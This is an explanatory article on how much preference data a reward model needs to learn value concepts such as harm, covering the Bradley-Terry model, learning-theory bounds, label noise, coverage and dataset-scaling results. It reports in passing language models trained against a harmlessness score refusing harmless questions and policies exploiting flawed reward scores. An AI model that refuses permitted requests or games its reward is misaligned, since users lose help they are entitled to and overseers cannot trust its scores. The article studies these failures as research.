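# How much preference data a reward model needs to learn value concepts such as fairness and harm

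## How a reward model learns a value word from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that reads a request and an AI system's answer and returns a single number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers train reward models because nobody can write a formula for what makes one answer kinder, fairer or less harmful than another, but almost anybody can compare two answers and pick one. The network learns from a large collection of these picks, and developers then use its scores to steer a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe a reward model that learns from the pooled preferences of many crowdworkers, and an optimiser that then adjusts the language model towards text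 that scores well. They prefer to regard the reward model as a target for the optimiser rather than as an accurate picture of human values.

Engineers first used human comparisons in robotics and text summarisation. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI later adopted them to reduce harm. Harm, like fairness and respect, is a value concept: people use it to evaluate conduct, and they disagree about where it applies. ("Value" also has a technical sense in reinforcement learning, an estimate of future reward, and Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, complains that papers on RLHF sometimes conflate the two.) In the basic procedure, the reward model is trained on human verdicts about particular pairs of answers, without a definition of harm, and must learn from them to score answers that no one has judged.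 The number of verdicts it needs depends on how each one is used and on what counts as success.

### One comparison, from prompt to score

Suppose a user's prompt asks a chatbot for help planning a bank robbery. The language model writes two responses: A declines and explains why, and B suggests an hour when the bank is quiet. An annotator reads both and follows an instruction for choosing between them. The bank robbery example comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Anthropic work behind a dataset that other developers have used widely. Crowdworkers tried to provoke bad answers, a practice called red-teaming, and at each turn chose the *more harmful* of two responses, so the other counted as better. Bai and colleagues deliberately left the meaning of "harmful" to the workers' intuition.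 They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

The workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred one response. Bai and colleagues threw out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, as simple choices between two responses. Lambert describes this as common practice in *Preference Data*. The reward model therefore receives a prompt, two texts and one bit showing which text the worker preferred, but not the worker's reason, if there was one.

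Turning bits into scores requires an assumption about how people's choices arise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item *i* a positive strength p(i), and supposes that a judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). A neural network can output any number, negative ones included, so one writes the strength as p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) then gives

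P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and it is easy to find preferences that don't fit it. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences.

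Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison the network incurs a loss,

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is small when the chosen response has a clear lead and large when it trails. Say that before training the refusal scores 0.2 and the robbery advice 0.5. The model then gives the refusal a probability of σ(−0.3), or 0.43, of being the annotator's choice, and the loss is 0.85. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is one minus that probability, 0.57, so the update presses the refusal's score up and the advice's score down with a force of 0.57. Once the scores have reached, say, 1.2 and −0.5, the probability is 0.85, the loss 0.17, and the remaining force only 0.15. A pair that the network already gets right teaches it little more.

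In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, the network that produces both scores is a language model with one extra layer on top, which computes a single number from the model's internal state at the end of the response. The same weights score every response, so the update also affects responses outside the pair. Lowering the score of one answer about a bank robbery also changes the scores of answers about burglary, and perhaps of answers about banks. This allows the network to generalise from a finite set of comparisons to new cases, but it can also lead the network to learn a concept that the annotators did not have in mind. Developers commonly pass through the data only once to reduce the risk that the network will memorise the pairs.

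Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the Bradley-Terry assumption is false, training finds the scores, among those the network can represent, whose predicted probabilities are closest to the annotators' real ones. Closeness here is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, with each kind of pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Pairs that never appear therefore have no weight. Even when the assumption is true and a perfect set of scores exists, the guarantee of recovering people's preferences covers only the pairs in the data.

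### What developers do with the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the language model unchanged. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. In rejection sampling, developers collect these top-scoring answers, often from batches of ten to thirty answers or more, and train the language model to write more like them.

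Reinforcement learning goes further. The language model writes an answer, the score serves as its reward, and the optimiser changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It does this many thousands of times. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the language model in training and π_ref a copy from before the training began. The second term is a fine for drifting away from the copy, and β sets the size of the fine. Developers impose it because the scores are only trustworthy near the sort of text on which the reward model learned.

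All these methods try to raise the score, which demands more of the reward model than prediction does. If the network overrates one of sixteen answers, the error makes that answer more likely to score highest. Lambert makes a related complaint in *Lecture 8* of the same course: developers train reward models to classify preferences accurately, although they want a well-behaved language model, so a good result on a test of reward models is "a proxy for a proxy".

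### Three standards of success

It follows that "the reward model has learned what harm is" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The most modest test of what a reward model has learned is held-out prediction. The developer sets aside some of the comparisons, trains on the rest, and checks whether the model gives the higher score to the response that the annotator preferred. Bai and colleagues set aside 5% of their data in their standard split. They also found that accuracy rose with the difference between the two scores, roughly as the formula σ predicts. This kind of evidence is easy to collect and improves with more of the same data, but it measures agreement with a particular group of annotators about a particular kind of pair. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons, where chance would give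 50%.

The preferred response in a pair can still be a bad one. Chehbouni and colleagues read some 4,200 of the conversations that crowdworkers had marked as the less harmful option in the Anthropic data. Only 11.8% contained what they called an acceptable answer, such as a refusal or an explanation of the danger. In 44.5% the model had failed by repeating the question or producing nonsense, and the other 43.7% were still harmful but had won because the alternative was worse. A reward model could predict such choices very well by learning that nonsense is preferred to abuse, but that would be a poor account of harm.

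Transfer to new cases is a harder standard to meet, because the reward model must score situations correctly even when they are unlike those in its training data. A random slice of the old data can't test this, so someone has to write new cases and decide the correct verdicts independently. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on such a set, covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it agreed with the intended verdict 86% of the time, against a reported human average of 75%. In one of the errors, on a question about how American presidential elections work, the reward model scored a fluent explanation with wrong numbers far above a response that admitted ignorance. Researchers had written the fluent response by hand, whereas every response in the training data came from a language model, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this difference caused the error.

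A later benchmark suggests that familiar tests overstate how well reward models perform. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,865 prompts for *RewardBench 2*, most of them unpublished questions from real users, and found that leading reward models scored 20 points or more below their results on the older RewardBench. Some of the drop must come from the format, since models have to pick the one right answer from four options on the new test and from two on the old one. The benchmark is also not mainly about value concepts, since safety is only one of its six domains, which include mathematics and factual accuracy.

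The most demanding standard is robustness to optimisation, meaning that the scores must stay accurate after a language model has been trained to raise them. Testing this requires optimising a language model against the reward model and then judging the results by some other means. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against the first reward model, using the second as a check. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave consistently higher scores than the second. This test is lenient, if anything, because both halves came from the same workers answering the same instruction, so it would miss any misunderstanding common to the whole dataset.

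A reward model from a different source can reveal problems that held-out comparisons miss. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, optimised language models against a harmlessness score derived from the Anthropic comparisons. When harmlessness carried most of the weight, the models refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while an independent one gave them lower scores. This is probably because a refusal is nearly always the better of two responses in red-teaming data, so nothing in the comparisons distinguishes avoiding harm from refusing. The problem did not appear on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts, because refusing was correct there. The reward model used in training was small and old, and a larger one might do better, but no held-out sample of red-teaming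 comparisons would have revealed the problem.

Malik and colleagues measured how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in use. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of answers from best-of-16 sampling. The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. In 17 training runs, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some high scorers did badly because they derived from a different family of language model than the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts. The researchers conclude that accuracy is a prerequisite but "not sufficient".

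### Three readings of "harm"

The modest standard can be fully met while the meaning of the word remains open. For example, "harm" could mean actual injury, actual injury without the victim's consent, or raised risk of injury. In the first of three cases, a man beats up a stranger. In the second, a woman pays for a tattoo, which hurts and breaks the skin. In the third, a drunk driver misses a cyclist by an inch and gets home.

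| Case | Actual injury | Actual injury without consent | Raised risk of injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault on a stranger | harm | harm | harm |
| Painful tattoo, with consent | harm | no harm | harm |
| Near miss by a drunk driver | no harm | no harm | harm |

(The tattoo counts under the risk reading because a needle raises the chance of a wound as far as it will go.)

Suppose each comparison pairs one of these events with an uneventful evening, and the annotator chooses the less harmful of the two. Under each reading, the uneventful evening scores 0, and an event scores −2 if it counts as harm and 0 if it doesn't. An assault counts as harm under all three readings, so the predicted probability that the annotator chooses the uneventful evening is σ(2), or 0.88, under each. The loss on every assault comparison is therefore the same for all three, whatever the label. Even a thousand of these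 comparisons give no basis for preferring one reading to another, and testing on held-out assaults can't distinguish them either.

The other two cases distinguish the readings, because each reading makes a different pair of predictions. On the tattoo, the consent reading predicts 0.5 and the others predict 0.88. On the near miss, the risk reading predicts 0.88 and the others predict 0.5. Readings that agree on all the comparisons so far are rival meanings, and a case on which their predictions differ is a diagnostic case. One label on each diagnostic case would not be conclusive, because annotators are inconsistent, but a modest number of repeated labels would do more to separate the readings than any number of further comparisons about assaults.

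Which reading the network has learned matters once someone uses its scores. If it has learned to equate harm with actual injury, it will lower the score of advice on getting a tattoo, but not of a story that recommends driving home drunk, as long as everyone in the story gets home unhurt. A language model trained to get high scores could learn to write such stories.

The risk reading appears in published annotation instructions. The guideline in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) defines a more harmless response as one "less likely to cause any form of harm", which is almost exactly the risk reading. The ranking rules of *BeaverTails* (2023) favour the answer that best removes the risk in the question and adds none. An instruction to an AI rater in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026)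 lists "encouraging risky behavior" as one form of harm, alongside bias and overconfident advice. None of these definitions mentions consent, so two conscientious annotators could follow any of them and still disagree about the tattoo. Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers no definition, so they could apply whichever reading came to mind and switch to another on the next pair.

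## How many comparisons the statistical bounds require

Three readings of "harm" can be tested one by one, but a network can represent far more, most of which nobody would think to write down. Statistical learning theory puts bounds on the number of comparisons needed to find the right one. No method can succeed with fewer comparisons than the lower bound, while some particular method will succeed with the number given by the upper bound. For what looks like a single problem, the number needed ranges from 20 to infinity, depending on who picks the cases, how reliable the verdicts are, and where developers will use the scores.

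### One bit per comparison

Suppose the meaning of "harm" depends on twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether consent cancels harm and whether a near miss counts. That gives 2^20 candidate meanings, about a million. A noiseless comparison has two possible outcomes, so at best it divides the remaining candidates into two groups and eliminates one. In the worst case, the larger group survives each time, so no strategy can guarantee eliminating more than half the candidates per comparison. Guaranteeing that only one meaning remains therefore takes at least 20 comparisons.

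Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, apply the same argument to rankings. A hundred responses have 100! possible orderings, so sorting them takes at least 525 comparisons. But if every response has a known position in a plane, whose axes might be bluntness and detail, and a person prefers whichever response is nearer to some ideal point, only about 12 million orderings are possible and the minimum drops to 24 comparisons. The whole saving depends on the assumption that two features determine the person's preferences. If nothing links one prompt to another, the responses to each prompt must be ranked from scratch. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, show that ranking A responses to each of S prompts then takes on the order of S × A × log A comparisons. For a hundred responses to each of a thousand prompts, that is about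 525,000.

### Why random cases cost more

Twenty comparisons suffice only if someone can find, at every step, a case that splits the remaining candidates evenly. Developers usually take cases roughly as they arise, which learning theory models as random draws from a fixed distribution. By the standard definition, given in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), a learner is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most ε. This must hold for every distribution and whichever candidate is the true one.

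The simplest learner picks any candidate that agrees with every verdict so far. Assume for now that the verdicts contain no mistakes and that the true meaning is among the candidates. A bad candidate, one that errs on more than a share ε of cases, agrees with one random verdict with probability below 1 − ε, and with n of them with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). If H is the set of candidates and |H| their number, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H| · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

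n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 2^20 candidates, 5% error and 95% confidence, n is (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.05, or about 337.

Random sampling needs 337 comparisons where ideal questions need 20 because most random cases don't expose a wrong candidate. A candidate that is wrong on 5% of cases gives the correct verdict on the other 95%, so it takes 59 random comparisons to be 95% sure of catching it. The other 278 are needed because any one of a million bad candidates could pass by chance. Even then, the 337 random comparisons identify only a meaning that is right 95% of the time, whereas the 20 ideal questions identify the exact meaning. Exact identification from random cases can be impractical. In the example with the plane, Jamieson and Nowak's formula implies that even a 50% chance of determining the order of a hundred responses takes about 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Their own procedure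 uses only pairs whose order earlier answers leave undetermined, and the number of comparisons it needs is, on average, a small multiple of the logarithm of the number of responses.

No learning algorithm can avoid the division by ε. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives the proof for classical learners, which uses one very common case and many rare ones. Suppose 80% of comparisons concern assaults, and twenty rarer kinds of case, such as tattoos and near misses, make up 1% each. The learner can't infer anything about one kind from another. An error rate of 5% allows it to misjudge five of the twenty. If it guesses on the kinds it hasn't seen, it will get about half of those wrong, so it needs to see about ten. That takes around 69 random comparisons, most of them about assaults.

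Counting candidates doesn't work when there are infinitely many, as there are if a network's weights can be any real numbers. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the count with the size of the largest set of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "harmful if the risk exceeds t", one for each threshold t, but their VC dimension is only 1 because no such rule labels a risky act harmless and a safer one harmful. For rules that weigh up d features, the VC dimension is about d. The theory also applies to reward functions because each one implies a rule for comparing pairs. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) makes this translation explicit, with a separate value for ties, which give the learner no information.

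Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) summarize the current bounds in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. For VC dimension d and error ε, the number of examples required grows as d/ε if the true rule belongs to the class, and as d/ε² if it may lie outside the class. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and 5% error, this gives 20,000 and 400,000 examples respectively, leaving out constants. Careful annotation of a value concept may be closer to an intermediate situation, in which the same case always gets the same verdict but no rule in the class reproduces all the verdicts. This consistency reduces the number of examples to the order of 1/ε for some classes, but doesn't reduce it for others.

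Taken literally, such bounds are far too high for real reward models. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, so the finite formula gives about 220 billion comparisons, yet networks learn something useful from a few thousand. The formula treats all settings as equally plausible, whereas a reward model starts from a base model that already distinguishes insults from apologies.

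### What noise costs

Annotators make mistakes, and the crudest remedy is to ask several of them about the same pair and follow the majority. Let p be the share of judgements that favour the better response. Bloch's lecture notes on learning theory state Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much an average is likely to differ from its expected value. By this inequality, the probability that the majority is wrong after n independent judgements is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). For 95% confidence, the bound requires n to be about 3 / (2(p − ½)²).

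| Judgements favouring the better response | Difference in score | Judgements that suffice by Hoeffding | Judgements actually needed | Most information per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 10 | 3 | 0.53 bits |
| 63% | 0.53 | 89 | about 40 | 0.05 bits |
| 55% | 0.20 | 600 | about 270 | 0.007 bits |

The middle row uses the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any bounded noise, but the numbers of judgements in the two columns grow at a similar rate. Once the margin is small, halving it quadruples the number of labels needed. The same inverse-square relationship applies to ranking many responses. According to *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016), finding the top k of n responses from random comparisons takes on the order of n log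 n comparisons divided by the squared gap between the responses in places k and k + 1.

The opening argument needs the correction shown in the last column, because a verdict yields one bit only if it is certain to be right. Even with a perfect choice of questions, separating the 2^20 meanings takes roughly 38 verdicts that are 90% reliable, or nearly 2,800 that are 55% reliable.

When annotators split 55 to 45 between two responses, the responses may be almost equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that few annotators notice. For example, a fluent medical answer may include a dangerous dose in its fourth paragraph. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls these pairs "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". In Xing's model, the better response wins with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in reward that a person would see on full reflection and β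 measures attention. The number of labels needed grows as 1/(βΔ)², so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many labels, and when β is zero no number of labels is enough. The formula is an assumption borrowed from economics, and nobody has measured β for the people who label chatbot answers. Still, it gives developers a reason to doubt that they should buy more labels before paying annotators to spend longer on each one.

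### Linear scores, and a policy that fails anyway

Nobody trains a reward model by labelling one pair six hundred times. Most labels go to new pairs, and the model pools them through features that the pairs share. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the simplest version. A pretrained network with its last layer removed turns each prompt and response into a list φ of d numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ · φ. If the true reward has this form, with weights θ*, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then ordinary training on n comparisons finds weights θ̂ for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

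‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

C is a constant, and a small regularising term is left out here. Doubling the number of features requires about twice the data, while cutting the error to a tenth requires a hundred times as much. The factor γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible difference in score. It is 0.25 when all responses have the same score and below 0.007 when scores can differ by 5. When two responses have very different scores, the higher-scoring one is nearly always preferred, so comparing them gives little information about the size of the difference.

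The norm with subscript Σ is the root mean square error, over the compared pairs in the dataset, in the learned weights' estimate of the reward difference between the two responses. The bound therefore limits the typical error on pairs like those in the data. If a feature has the same value in both responses of every pair, its weight can be very wrong even when the norm is zero.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this can ruin a policy however much data there is. Their example is abstract, but one can read it as a choice among four answers that differ in danger and politeness. The true reward gives danger a weight of −1 and politeness a weight of 0.1, so the safe polite answer scores 0.1, the safe curt one 0, the dangerous polite one −0.9 and the dangerous curt one −1. Of n comparisons, all but one are between the two dangerous answers. The last is between the dangerous curt answer and the safe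 curt one, and the annotator picks the dangerous one with probability 0.27. When this happens, training gives danger a positive weight, and a policy that maximises the learned score will typically choose a dangerous answer. The expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n greater than one. The mistake has little effect on the error measured in the norm, because it affects only one pair in n.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest reward compatible with the data. This lowers the estimated reward of the safe polite answer only slightly, because that answer differs from the safe curt one only in politeness, which many comparisons cover. It lowers the estimated reward of the dangerous answers much more, and the policy's shortfall now shrinks as 1/√n. In general, the shortfall is at most the bound above multiplied by a coverage factor, which is large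 when the best policy relies on features that seldom vary in the data. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They see this as a rationale for the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning.

Achieving coverage can take many samples. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes a worst case in which the starting model rarely writes the best answer. If the model writes it once in ten thousand attempts, the developer needs about ten thousand samples to see it once. The paper also gives a lower bound, in terms of coverage and dimension, for every method that learns only from pairs the starting model wrote.

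The square-root law also does not cover full neural networks. When the reward is a nonlinear function of its parameters, the corresponding bound from Zhu and colleagues contains a term that does not vanish as n grows, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

Optimisation imposes a separate limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons if it may drift from its starting point by a KL divergence of at most K. They suppose that the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about the others the policy knows nothing, so it can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM. The gain is at most

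s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

If p is 1%, increasing the number of comparisons from ten thousand to a million raises the limit set by the data from 3.3 to 4.5 standard deviations. The formula assumes independence, which is a strong assumption because it rules out learning about one response from another except through the crude parameter p. The formula still fits experiments with trained reward models well.

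### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues combine reliability and coverage in one bound that holds for any class of scoring functions. A reward model orders two responses correctly whenever its error in estimating the difference between their scores is smaller than the true difference, called the margin.

The size of the errors depends on a quantity called connectivity, λ. It compares how much two scoring functions disagree about score differences on the training pairs with how much they disagree on the cases where the developer will use the scores. λ is the smallest ratio of the first disagreement to the second for any two functions the network could represent. If all the training pairs concern assaults and the later cases include tattoos, λ is zero, because the rival readings of "harm" agree on every assault but disagree about tattoos. The bound then guarantees nothing, however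 much data the developer collects. In the linear model, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. This eigenvalue measures how much the compared pairs vary along the feature, or mixture of features, on which they vary least.

The accuracy of the trained model is, with high probability, at least

(share of test pairs with a margin of k or more) − D · (complexity) / (k²λ)

for any threshold k, where D is a constant and the complexity term grows with the richness of the network and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Low connectivity therefore acts like a cut in the size of the dataset.

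Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors on 16 artificial items whose true scores came from a small neural network. In one experiment, they kept the order of the items but spaced the scores evenly, which widened the narrowest margins. This markedly improved accuracy when there were few comparisons, especially on the closest pairs, but the advantage faded as data accumulated. In another experiment, they changed how the rejected items were drawn. Very easy and very hard comparisons both lowered connectivity. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. This is expected because connectivity is a worst-case measure, and the two functions that the data fail to separate may be unrelated to the true one.

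They then trained a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They always tested on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection covering general instructions, with labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
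| PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP, preferences from online forums | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With the same number of comparisons, accuracy differed by up to eight points between datasets. SHP led to higher accuracy than the two safety datasets despite its narrower margins, presumably because its pairs vary in more of the ways that the test pairs do. Four datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, and connectivity ranks the two safety datasets in the wrong order, although their difference in accuracy is within the noise. The test also measured general quality. On a test of harm, the order might well reverse, because connectivity depends on both the dataset and what it is used for.

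### What best-of-N collection changes

Developers can widen margins by using best-of-N sampling to make the pairs. A judge picks the best of N candidate responses from a language model, and the developers pair it with one of the others, either the worst or one taken at random. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs. In an idealised version, where the rejected response is drawn independently, the learned scores keep the true order and the margins grow in proportion to N. For example, if one response is better than 90% of what the model writes and another is better than 60%, their learned scores differ by about 0.4 when N = 2, which corresponds to a 60% preference for the better response. When N = 16, the difference is about 6, which corresponds to a near-certain preference.

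Connectivity, by contrast, falls as N grows, and the bounds on it shrink exponentially in N. Nearly every pair comes to contain one of the very best responses, and comparisons between middling ones disappear. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) proves a related limit. When judges report only the winner of a group, the number of comparisons needed for a full ranking grows without bound as the weakest item's chance of winning approaches zero.

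Which effect dominates depends on the size of the dataset. On artificial data, a larger N gave better accuracy when there were few pairs, but N = 2 matched or beat the alternatives from 8,192 pairs upwards, and at 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to ten points higher than that of N = 8. This reversal did not appear on real prompts from UltraFeedback, where 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2 but required twice as many generated responses.

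Using a quarter as many labels cuts the work fourfold only if picking the best of sixteen takes no more effort than picking the better of two. Pukdee and colleagues say that finding a winner takes log₂ N comparisons, which is four for sixteen candidates, but that is the number of *rounds* in a knockout tournament. The tournament takes fifteen comparisons. At that rate the 2,048 pairs represent 30,720 judgements, and the simpler method needs far fewer. A large N saves effort when a judge can spot the best candidate at a glance, perhaps with images, but that seems unlikely for sixteen subtly different answers about a moral dilemma.

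The mix of candidates also matters, because the learned margin between two responses is wider when the model often writes responses of intermediate quality. For safety, where the main distinction is between harmful and acceptable answers, Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend including many mediocre candidates that are flawed but not dangerous. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with N = 4, accuracy was highest when they added candidates from the lower part of the quality range and fell substantially when they added good ones.

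### What the bounds take for granted

The Bradley-Terry bounds assume that a true score exists. Pukdee and colleagues also simulated preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. After 131,072 comparisons, the model's predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when true scores existed. Xing found such preferences in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

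The bounds with the fastest rates also assume that the network can represent the true score. If annotators care about consent and none of the d features captures it, the slower rate of d/ε² applies, and it guarantees only that the error will be close to that of the best rule that ignores consent, even if that rule is bad.

Finally, the PAC guarantee applies only to new cases from the same distribution as the training cases. Connectivity relaxes this requirement, but someone must then know in advance which cases will matter. Suppose that consent makes a difference in 2% of the training comparisons. A reading of "harm" that gets all of those wrong and the rest right has an error rate of 2%, so it meets the 5% standard, and the 337 comparisons aren't guaranteed to rule it out. If a developer then uses the reward model for a surgical clinic's chatbot, where consent might make a difference in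 half the questions, the same reading will be wrong half the time.

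## What reward models gain in practice as preference datasets grow

Published preference datasets range from a few thousand comparisons to forty million, so we can compare the bounds with results in practice. Doubling a dataset has usually raised accuracy by at most a few percentage points on test pairs like those in the training data. On other pairs, extra data has often made no difference, and results on some measures of harmlessness have got worse.

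### From 64,000 comparisons to 2.9 million

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They estimated that each doubling of the data added about 1.1% to a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, had about 2.9 million comparisons for Meta's chatbot, more than five doublings of the earlier dataset. They still saw accuracy rising and wrote that their reward models had "not yet saturated".

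The rate of improvement depends on the dataset. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the largest average gain, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling. Larger models gained less from each doubling, perhaps because they had already learned part of what the comparisons could teach during pretraining. Reward models reached 95% of their final accuracy with only 10% to 25% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, but needed at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF. One reason may be that many HH-RLHF pairs consist of two very similar responses. However, training only on pairs with dissimilar responses helped the smallest model and hardly changed the larger ones.

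On RewardBench, whose questions come from other sources, more data often failed to raise the same reward models' scores and sometimes lowered them. In one comparison, a model trained on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF scored higher than one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. This was presumably on the safety questions, where PKU-SafeRLHF led at every size, since HH-RLHF led on reasoning. A developer who wanted a reward model for safety would therefore have done better to switch to PKU-SafeRLHF than to collect fourteen times as much HH-RLHF data.

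Shen and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. With 30% of the labels swapped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and the researchers describe all four datasets as "extremely noise invariant". This measure overstates robustness, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing retains 71% of it, and retaining 79% means an accuracy of 55%. The 79% came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, and that model may have learned very little from the corrupted labels. The robustness looks real on UltraFeedback, where every model kept at least 93% of its best accuracy.

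Accuracy can stay high despite so much noise because it depends only on which response is ahead, not on the size of the lead. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time. Swapping 30% of the labels lowers A's share to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%, so A is still ahead. But the margin shrinks, and the reward models' predicted probabilities did move closer to 0.5 as the noise increased. At this noise level, every lead over 50% falls to two fifths of its former size, so by the inverse-square rule the same certainty takes about six times as many labels.

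Random swaps are also the least harmful kind of error, because they don't favour either reading of a word. If annotators consistently overlook consent, their errors all bias the reward model in the same direction, and more labels from them only make it more confident in the mistake.

### Forty million pairs

Two projects in 2025 far exceeded Meta's total. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million for training. Over 99% of the samples contained text written by language models. Human annotators verified a small set of labels. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-judged pairs as examples, and the researchers kept adding pairs that resembled the reward model's latest mistakes. They filtered the remaining tens of millions automatically, partly with a separate reward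 model trained only on the human-verified labels.

In an experiment on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million pairs without this checking produced no improvement over the project's initial reward model. But about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

A smaller experiment isolates the contribution of the human annotators. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average to 71.4. With a description of the task and a guideline for judging the pair, they raised it to 72.1, and with search engines, language models and a full verification protocol, to 74.2. The same people therefore produced eight times the improvement when they had better means of judging. (Small datasets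 built around written rubrics take this idea further.)

Safety scores also improved, but much more on one benchmark than on the other. An earlier Skywork reward model, with the same base model and roughly 80,000 training pairs, scored 93.3 on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, and the new one scored 96.7. On the harmlessness part of RMB, the score rose from 56.8 to 82.8. Part of that gain may be closer agreement with GPT models about what counts as harm, because GPT-4 supplied most of RMB's labels, subject to human checks, and GPT-4o was among the models that labelled Skywork's training data.

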